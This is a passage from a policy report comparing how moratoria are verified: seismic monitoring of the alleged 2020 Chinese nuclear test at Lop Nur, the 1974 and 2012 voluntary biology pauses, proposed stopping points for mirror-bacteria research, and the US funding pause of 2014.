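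The two governments then wrote this kind of access into the treaty. Each could measure on site any test the other planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. By then, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute, each side had carried out about 300 more underground tests. The scientific dispute faded as the two countries' seismologists began to work together. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes the conversion from magnitude to yield as well established for medium-sized tests at the major test sites.

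Both governments could accept some uncertainty because a small breach mattered little. Designers would learn hardly anything from a 170-kiloton test that they could not learn from a 150-kiloton one. But almost all weapons development could continue beneath the limit. Anyone who sets a compute threshold for AI training has to consider the same trade-off.

### Zero yield

The 1996 treaty does not specify a minimum yield because, SWP explains, negotiators wanted to avoid creating a loophole. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that they all understood a nuclear explosion to mean one with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In such a reaction, each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average, so the energy release grows very quickly. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at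 Lop Nur*, object that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the exact boundary is technically difficult to draw. Hydronuclear experiments like those Eisenhower approved in 1959 would now break the rule whenever their chain reactions became supercritical.

Much weapons research remains legal. In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with high explosive under conditions in which any chain reaction dies out. The United States has carried out 34 of these experiments in Nevada since 1992 and plans three a year by the end of the decade. SWP puts the nuclear energy released at the equivalent of about a tenth of a milligram of TNT. Scientists use the results, along with data from powerful lasers and X-ray machines, to check computer models of their weapons.

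Distant observers cannot distinguish a subcritical experiment from one that goes very slightly supercritical, because neither produces a recognisable signal. Satellite pictures help little, because China, Russia and the United States have all been building at their test sites, and the work looks similar. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

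### What the monitoring system can detect

The Vienna-based Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. Their instruments record tremors, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases.

*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) gives the detection limit of the CTBTO's monitoring system as about 500 tons of TNT. That is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion and a tenth of the five-kiloton limit that the Geneva experts set in 1958. The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but its limit is about five trillion times the energy that SWP gives for a subcritical experiment.

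*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the system finds a tremor. Software compares the average signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and flags a possible arrival when the ratio jumps. It then searches for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations, and analysts review the result. Many stations combine the signals from a group of sensors to suppress noise. In theory, 16 sensors together can detect a signal a quarter the size of the smallest that one sensor could detect.

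Kitov also shows that the routine process misses many small events. Between 2003 and 2025 the CTBTO listed more than 5,000 events in a large region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Small earthquakes should be much more common than larger ones, but below about magnitude 4 the list contains fewer than expected, and the shortfall grows as magnitude decreases. Magnitude 4 corresponds to a well-coupled explosion (one in close contact with the surrounding rock) of 250 tons by the Semipalatinsk formula and 1.3 kilotons by the Nevada formula. The figure of 500 tons therefore seems reasonable for this region, but it is only approximate.

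Analysts can detect much smaller explosions when they know where to look. At known test sites, comparing a new signal with recordings of earlier events may reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less, according to a 2020 report that Liang quotes. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judged that the system could detect a 15-ton explosion at the Russian site on Novaya Zemlya. Temporary or national stations nearby may detect even smaller explosions. In northeast China, seismologists detected chemical explosions of one or two tons from about 300 kilometres away.

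Mining was once a serious worry for test monitoring, because industry sets off about five million tons of explosive a year. If every blast shook the ground as efficiently as a nuclear test, analysts would have to examine several events above magnitude 3 every hour. But mines usually fire a big charge as a series of small ones, which breaks rock more effectively and weakens the tremor. Khalturin and colleagues found only about a hundredth as many detectable blasts as the assumption of equal efficiency predicted.

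The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections when instrument readings are inconclusive. An inspection team could look for radioactive gases and other traces near the source of a tremor, but the member states, not the inspectors, would decide what had happened. The treaty also encourages governments to announce chemical explosions of more than 300 tons. None of these provisions will apply until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine are still missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

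### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that China had carried out a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020, Michigan Public (2026) reported. DiNanno said China had used decoupling to hide its tests and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 treaty.

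Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, described some of the evidence. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. It also urged the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium.

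Floyd issued a statement on each of those two days. In the first, he said the monitoring system had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test. In the second (CTBTO, 2026), he said it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Greenwich time. He added that they were far below 500 tons and that the data could not show what had caused them. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain. The statements don't contradict each other, but a reader could easily have taken the first to clear China. Floyd had earlier called 500 tons the limit for detecting tests, but in the second statement he called it the limit for identifying them. The second wording is better, since the system had detected something smaller.

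NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. Explosions produce mostly compressional waves, while earthquakes usually produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. The compressional waves in this signal were relatively strong, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR warned that a natural earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place," its head of verification, Ben Dando, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

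Larger tremors are much easier to classify. A magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur in February 2022 produced waves about a hundred times as large as those of the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk could compare recordings from many stations, and found in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) that the event resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

Small tremors are also common in the region, so a faint one on a June afternoon is not remarkable in itself. Kitov reprocessed three days of data from an area of western China roughly 750 kilometres across, without knowing the time of the alleged test. This more sensitive method found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the CTBTO's reviewed list had one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which Kitov took as a sign that most came from mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed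 these automatic detections, so some may be spurious.

Satellite images were inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. However, the site is large, and a test in an existing tunnel might not have left any signs visible to a satellite.

SWP is much more confident that the event was a nuclear test. It argues that the signal matches neither an earthquake nor normal mining, and that the second event, 12 seconds later, was the roof of the cavity collapsing. NORSAR does not share SWP's judgement about the signal. The collapse explanation is hard to reconcile with the CTBTO's positions for the two events, which are about 60 kilometres apart. Analysts cannot locate such weak events precisely, so both may have come from the same place, but the same uncertainty undermines SWP's statement that they came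 from beneath the test site. Osugi puts the CTBTO's positions more than 100 kilometres from the site.

Even on-site inspectors might have struggled, because the treaty limits their search to an area of 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 kilometres across. One inspection could not have covered both positions.

The US government may have evidence that it has not published. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a Washington Post report from March that American intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small tests. But at the time of Osugi's analysis, nobody had announced finding radioactive traces from the 2020 event. Such traces would have been much stronger evidence than a tremor.

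### From magnitude to yield

The Semipalatinsk formula gives a first estimate of how large the explosion was, if it was one. Rearranged for a magnitude of 2.75, it becomes

log10(yield in kilotons) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

The yield is then 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons, for an explosion packed tightly in hard rock. The National Academies' 1997 book gives constants of 4.45 and 0.77 for the same site, which would put the yield at 6 tons. The two published Nevada formulas give between 36 and 50 tons. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons, and the US State Department estimated 10 tons.

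No published test of known yield settles which formula suits Lop Nur at this size, and all the formulas rely mainly on much larger explosions. One experiment suggests that the Semipalatinsk formula works fairly well for small ones. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists twice fired nine tons of chemical explosive in central Kazakhstan and recorded magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, compared with a predicted 2.9. The magnitude of the 2020 event is also uncertain. An error of 0.3 would not be surprising for a weak signal at a single good station, and it would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

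Decoupling makes the range far wider. The usual figure for its greatest effect, a factor of 70, comes from one explosion, a 380-ton nuclear test called Sterling that the United States conducted in 1966 in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 72 times weaker than normal. Multiplying 5.4 tons by 70 gives about 380 tons, so on this reading a repeat of Sterling could produce the signal that the station in Kazakhstan recorded. When the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across, the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker.

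The 380-ton ceiling is also uncertain, because the National Research Council defines the decoupling factor as a reduction in the size of the seismic waves but sometimes applies it directly to the yield. The two methods give different limits, since magnitude rises by only 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If decoupling made the waves 70 times smaller, the same explosion without decoupling would have had a magnitude of about 4.6, which corresponds to 1.6 kilotons.

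| Assumption, for magnitude 2.75 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Well coupled, Semipalatinsk formula | 5 tons |
| Well coupled, Nevada formulas | 36 to 50 tons |
| Decoupled, yield appears 40 times smaller | 220 tons |
| Decoupled, yield appears 70 times smaller | 380 tons |
| Decoupled, waves 40 times smaller | 740 tons |
| Decoupled, waves 70 times smaller | 1,600 tons |

(The last four rows use the Semipalatinsk formula.)

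A decoupling factor of 70 is unlikely at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the site's salt-lake setting suits decoupling. But the National Research Council found that the site lacks the thick salt deposits a large cavity would require, and China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. For hard rock, the council advises monitors to assume a factor of no more than 40. It thinks a cautious violator would count on a factor of only 10 to 20 and would not attempt a yield above 500 tons. Large cavities in hard rock are expensive, and natural cracks may let radioactive gas escape.

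SWP multiplies the American estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40, which gives a yield of 200 to 400 tons. It concludes that this strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because legal experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. SWP's multiplication is valid only if China muffled the explosion (known as decoupling), which is itself part of the accusation. Without decoupling, one or two lorry-loads of ordinary explosive could have produced the same magnitude.

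The range also matters for weapons design. Liang recounts that the council judged tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield bombs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. A test at any yield estimated in the table would have been legal under the 1974 treaty, since even the largest is about a hundredth of that treaty's limit. The zero-yield ban prohibits even a five-ton nuclear explosion, though it allows the detonation of five tons of chemical explosive.

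### The moratorium since October 2025

The dispute arose while the moratorium was under pressure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump, citing Russian and Chinese testing, ordered the United States to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the announcement. Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, responded by proposing that Russia prepare for tests, which he said it could carry out at short notice on Novaya Zemlya.

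American law makes the ambiguity more dangerous, because a tremor that nobody can identify could help end a halt that has lasted more than thirty years. The moratorium that Congress adopted in 1992 lets the United States resume testing if another country tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, and the United States did not resume testing in response, but SWP thinks the allegations against China and Russia might provide a legal justification for doing so.

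A Clinton-era directive allows six to ten months to restart testing with a simple test that uses few instruments, two to three years for a fully instrumented one and up to five years for tests of new weapons. In 1961, after a much shorter halt, the United States needed only about two weeks to fire a first small device.

The United States has tried to get better at detecting decoupled tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives, along with radioactive tracers, in a tunnel at the Nevada site, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Scientists will use the data to check their models and detection software. They need more data, since the National Research Council could find only three nuclear explosions in cavities, one of them muffled by an unknown amount. For hard rock it had only chemical explosions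 of up to about ten tons. The new experiment may improve later judgements about Lop Nur, but it cannot replace the missing recordings from nearby stations for June 2020.

No government has announced a nuclear test since North Korea's in September 2017. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out that all 187 signatories of the 1996 treaty have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose. At the end of August 2026, the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption of testing could set off "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). SWP noted that month that the United States had not yet paid its 2026 contribution to the monitoring system.

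Rodgers and Bermudez would prefer that the United States not resume full-scale testing. If it insists on equal treatment, they suggest an agreement to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, with open monitoring. This would bring the legal limit closer to what the worldwide network can identify, and most of the yields estimated for the June 2020 event would fall below it. But the agreement would legalise tests that help designers improve their weapons. Inspectors would also have to measure yields again, in a range where the same seismic magnitude can mean either 5 tons or more than a kiloton, so the parties would need instruments beside each explosion, as in 1988.

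## Two pauses on laboratory experiments

A laboratory experiment, unlike a nuclear explosion, gives off no signal that instruments outside the building can detect. Biologists have nevertheless agreed twice, in 1974 and 2012, to pause certain experiments, with no inspectors or law to enforce the agreement. The scientists who did the work wrote the terms, and each had to judge which of their own experiments the terms covered.

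### The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and they called the product recombinant DNA. They often attached a piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and let the bacterium multiply. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried about where the new combinations might spread and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the matter.

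Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, chaired the committee that answered. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked "scientists throughout the world" to join its members in voluntarily putting off two types of experiment.

Type 1 experiments involved making new plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, that it did not already have. They included making plasmids that combined resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature. Type 2 experiments involved joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not the viruses caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

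The committee was more lenient about joining animals' own DNA to bacterial DNA. It advised scientists not to undertake such experiments "lightly", because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but it did not ask anyone to stop. Four of the eleven signers had already done work of this kind, with DNA from frogs or fruit flies. The halt also covered the signers' own work, which weakens any suspicion that they set its limits to exempt themselves. Two of the four, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had built plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and Berg had earlier shelved a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*.

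The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The second condition let the pause end before anyone knew how dangerous the experiments were. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a group to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

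Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light.

### From a halt to containment

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The scientists could not learn whether the experiments were dangerous unless somebody did some of them. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk".

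The participants resolved this circular problem by choosing the second way of ending the pause. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts their agreement that containment should be designed into every experiment and should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. There would be four levels of physical containment. Scientists would add biological containment by using bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They would estimate the risks by intuition at first and revise the estimates as they learned more. The participants still judged a few experiments too dangerous for any laboratory at the time.

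In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into guidelines. At the lowest level researchers could work on an open bench with ordinary care, and at the highest they needed sealed rooms with airlocks. The guidelines still banned some experiments, such as giving bacteria a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if this could make the drug less effective as a treatment. So part of Type 1 remained banned, while scientists could now do much of Type 2 under very strict containment. The rules bound only researchers with NIH funding, although many others followed them.

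Writers disagree about when the pause ended because new rules gradually replaced it. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates it from 1974 to 1976, a span of nearly two years. It lasted seven months if counted only to Asilomar, where scientists agreed on terms for resuming.

The 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do certain experiments, whereas the guidelines allowed experiments under set conditions, and this changed what a checker had to look for. Checking compliance with the letter would have required knowing which pieces of DNA a scientist had joined. An inspector could check some of the guidelines' conditions by looking at the building, such as whether a laboratory had an airlock. But an airlock does not show what people are doing behind it, and some of the other conditions were as hard to check as the experiments had been. In 1977 researchers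 at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified in work on the rat insulin gene. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the public learned of it months later from a reporter at *Science*.

Graded containment was also easier to adjust than a halt. When experience suggested that the early fears had been too great, the NIH could lower the containment level for one class of experiment without changing the others, and it relaxed the rules in steps from 1978. A halt has no intermediate levels, so any doubt about it becomes an argument over whether to end it.

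### The bird flu pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. By 2011 two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had produced viruses with an H5N1 surface protein that could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his team's result at a meeting in Malta that September, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. An intense public argument followed over whether an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic.

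On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from around the world, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to a release from the journal *Nature*, included in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they would stop research on highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals". They would also stop experiments with the viruses that had already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research and research on other kinds of influenza could continue.

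According to *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013), the letter by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues that later ended the pause, the signers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies. They could meet the first two aims by talking, while the third depended on governments. None of the three required anyone to conclude that the experiments were worth the risk, whereas Berg's committee had at least asked for a programme to measure the hazards.

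In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended extending the pause beyond 60 days, until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had a fixed end date and instead depended on a condition that each country would meet at its own speed, if at all.

Grady reported in January that *Nature* and *Science* planned to leave out some details of the studies, but by June both journals had published the studies in full while the pause was still in effect. This did not break the pause, which covered experiments and not publication. The teams had finished the work that caused the alarm before the pause began, so it could only delay further experiments.

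In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in October 2012 that scientists needed more experiments to judge the danger, since the published papers had shown that such viruses could adapt to mammals. They also pointed to progress on safety rules. A Dutch advisory commission had found the enhanced level 3 containment at Fouchier's laboratory adequate, while Canada's public health agency had decided that viruses able to spread efficiently between people required level 4, the highest. The United States had yet to publish its conditions, but the three scientists thought it "unreasonable" to wait for every country.

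Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. It had lasted a little more than a year, about six times as long as they had planned. They said its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. They told colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the research. Researchers in the Netherlands, Canada and China could resume work, but those in the United States, and anyone elsewhere who depended on American funding, could not. The United States was the largest funder of influenza research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

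The people whose work had stopped therefore decided when conditions were good enough to resume it. They had an obvious stake in that decision, but they also knew more about the work than almost anyone else, and they waited ten months longer than they had promised.

### Why scientists complied

Neither pause had a way to detect violations from a distance, as seismic networks do for underground nuclear tests. Researchers can do forbidden and permitted experiments in the same rooms with the same equipment, and nothing outside the building would show which they were doing. The same is true of small AI experiments. An inspector would have needed to read laboratory notebooks, and a scientist who meant to cheat could have kept some work out of them.

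Compliance depended on how academic science works. Few laboratories had the viruses, secure rooms and skill to do the H5N1 experiments, and the people who ran those laboratories knew one another. Academic scientists also gain little from a secret experiment, because they get jobs and grants by publishing, and publishing a forbidden result would reveal that they had broken the pause. Colleagues can then shun the offender, journals can reject the paper and funders can withdraw their money.

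This deters people who want credit for what they find, but not scientists in a weapons programme, who never expected to publish. An open letter in *Science* was very unlikely to interrupt the secret Soviet programme. Companies fall in between. They can profit from a result without publishing it, but they usually have to disclose a good deal to get a patent or a drug licence.

Publication is also a slow way to detect a breach. A paper typically appears many months after the experiment, by which time several people know how to repeat it. Under the 1958 moratorium, governments had at least some hope of learning about an explosion within days.

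Both groups defined much of what they halted by its expected result. Type 1 covered plasmids that "might result in" new resistance, and the 2012 pause covered research that led to more transmissible viruses. Such a rule targets the danger directly, but scientists have to predict the outcome before they know whether the rule applies. A researcher who studies how H5N1 makes mammals ill might produce a more transmissible virus without intending to, and two honest laboratories could classify the same plan differently. Type 2 was clearer because it depended on whether the DNA came from an animal virus, regardless of what the scientist hoped to learn. However, it also stopped harmless experiments with harmless viruses.

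Rules about expected results also permit closely related work. In 2012 a laboratory could have studied the same question in another dangerous strain of influenza. The US government's 2014 funding pause covered more viruses.

The halted work was easy to restart, so the pauses had no lasting effect unless something replaced them, as the containment rules did in 1976. Nobody can take back a published result, so when a pause on such research starts matters more than how long it lasts. The 2012 pause came a few months too late to affect the two results that prompted it, and a ten-year halt starting on the same day would not have affected them either.

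### Mirror bacteria

Since 2024 biologists have been trying to stop work towards mirror bacteria at a much earlier stage. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and someone would have to build one, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot flip all of an ordinary cell's molecules at once.

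In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to make mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Some bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could find food outdoors. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The group included researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most members were sceptical of the danger at first.

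Their timing was far better than in 2012. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, and that experts expect doing so would take another 10 to 30 years. A ban on making the finished organism would therefore disrupt almost no research today, but it would achieve little if scientists completed every earlier step.

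Those steps are mostly useful research. Chemists make mirror proteins as possible drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Other scientists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts to understand how cells work. Adamala and colleagues point out that once somebody can do that, the same procedure would produce a mirror cell if they could also make mirror versions of all the parts. Researchers in each field could reach their own goal without anyone intending to make a mirror cell.

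In their 2024 article, Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody be allowed to do research *with the goal* of creating mirror bacteria. This limit is defined by the purpose of the research and has the same weakness as the 2012 pause. They would also prevent the production of a complete mirror genome and of a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They want no new restrictions on other research into mirror molecules.

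The limits on components are more concrete, but a laboratory would approach them gradually. Chemists can already make stretches of mirror DNA or RNA about a thousand letters long, while the smallest genome known to support a free-growing bacterium has roughly half a million. Somewhere between those lengths, a laboratory would have enough mirror genes to support such a bacterium, and it may not be obvious which gene completes the set.

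Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, consider the 2024 statement strong but incomplete. Two of these five researchers signed it. The group worries that some readers will think it allows everything up to the final, trivial step, and that others will think it forbids any research that could ever help reach that step, which would cover all of biochemistry. They propose five points where scientists could stop and reassess.

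| Do not go on to make | What stays open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Mirror molecules that chemists can make without one | Stops useful research that involves no mirror molecules |
| A mirror ribosome | Every other mirror component | Gives up a promising way to produce mirror drugs |
| A membrane or wall around mirror machinery | Mirror ribosomes and what they produce | Very close to a living cell |
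| A mirror cell that can reproduce | Mirror cells that cannot | Little reason to build such cells and then stop |
| A mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Mirror bacteria that need special conditions | Others could remove the safeguards |

Evans and colleagues suggest that the forbidden step, for now, could be making a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the molecular machine that builds a cell's proteins, though they do not insist on any one line. No mirror cell could live without one, so work on all the other parts could continue safely. Scientists would also know exactly when they had crossed the line. By contrast, they call a barrier weak if it depends on a vague word, such as a rule that permits gene editing only for "serious" diseases, or if it picks an arbitrary point on a continuous scale.

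Their model of a strong barrier is the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that the patient's children would inherit. They say this line has held for 50 years, which is too generous, because in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The line was so clear that almost everyone condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But hardly anyone outside his circle had known in time to stop him. A clear line makes a violation undeniable once people learn of it, but it doesn't help them learn of it sooner.

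Evans and colleagues rely on the same pressures that worked in 1974, and expect most researchers to avoid being "labeled a rogue scientist". A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* objects that they pay too little attention to people who would build mirror organisms to cause harm. A published list of stopping points would not hinder such people.

Monitoring supplies may be a better way to notice them. Adamala and colleagues suggest tracking purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. These have few uses at present, so a large order from an unknown buyer would stand out before the work was finished. Neither of the earlier pauses involved an ingredient whose purchase would stand out in this way. Such orders will be harder to spot if mirror drugs succeed and factories start buying the same chemicals by the tonne. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear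 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that it may now be possible to detect the organism itself, which could help to contain an outbreak but would come too late to prevent one.

### The line in 2026

Scientists agree much more about whether to make a mirror organism than about where research towards one should stop. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 article, called for unambiguous technical milestones as stopping points. The biochemist Andrew Ellington thought a mirror ribosome "might be a red line", because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Others replied that large technical hurdles might remain even after somebody had made a mirror ribosome. One member of the planning committee thought it premature to identify any measures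 for reducing the risk.

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror ribosome, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. Zhu sees possible benefits in new drugs and in enzymes that could break down plastic. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review feature from April 2026, Zhu and others call a broad moratorium on early research premature. Drawing the line at mirror ribosomes, the clearest place available, would therefore halt an active research programme, whereas the ban on mirror bacteria would not stop any work now under way.

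Official bodies have not chosen between these positions. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) noted that some scientists regard the ribosome as a red line, but left open which precursors to avoid, "if any". In March, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that several basic mirror parts already exist and that further progress could enable more people to make the organism. In October, *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, urged policymakers to discuss stopping points while no one can yet make the organism.

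Funders have moved faster. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several in the United States have said they will not pay for work on mirror life, and that Britain's national research funder lists mirror biology among the subjects open to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's international *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations on where to place the limits. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was still explaining the basic science to officials so that they could begin to discuss rules.

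## Two pauses on research funding

In July 2026 the US government decided to no longer fund the creation of mirror organisms. It did not make creating them a crime, and a laboratory with other money may still try. The decision is part of a policy on dangerous biology that grew out of a suspension of federal funding in 2025. An earlier funding pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, covered experiments with influenza and with the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases.

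A government can stop funding an experiment on the day it decides to, because doing so changes only its own conduct. Forbidding the experiment requires a law and a way to find out whether people obey it. To find the work it funds, a government needs no seismographs or informers, because every grant is in its own accounts. However, a funding pause does not cover work paid for by companies, charities or other governments. Grant files also contain researchers' descriptions of planned work, so officials have to guess what the work will produce.

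### The pause of October 2014

The first pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. On 17 October 2014 the US government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. Such projects are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

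The voluntary pause of 2012 covered only research on the ability of one kind of bird flu to spread, while the funding pause covered research on making any influenza virus more harmful or better able to spread. In answers to common questions that November, the US government (2014) explained that the funding pause did not cover computer models or isolated genes, because it applied only to research that produced infectious virus. Laboratories could also keep testing naturally occurring viruses, unless they expected the tests to strengthen the viruses.

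The effect on work already under way depended on the type of agreement. Under a contract, the government buys a specified piece of work, and the government stopped contract work that met the definition. A grant supports a researcher's own project, and the government asked grant recipients to pause voluntarily. But grant money usually arrives in yearly instalments, and NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards, so a researcher who declined to stop would eventually have run out of federal money for the experiments. The government also asked researchers with other sources of funding to pause, but had no means of enforcing the request.

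The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research, which it expected to do in less than a year.

### Eighteen projects, then 21

NIH had a complete list of its grants but still had to work out which ones to stop. It identified 18 projects that might include covered experiments, then wrote to ask the researchers in charge to assess whether the pause applied. The *Meeting Minutes* (2014) of NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, describe the procedure at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that ran the exercise. Each case went from the official managing the grant to an internal committee, then to the institute's leadership and then to the director of NIH. Researchers had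 about 90 days to submit material.

Other agencies decided for themselves whether the pause applied to their work. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that none of the agency's projects fell under it. The Department of Agriculture reached the same conclusion about its bird flu research, because its researchers infected poultry and the pause concerned mammals.

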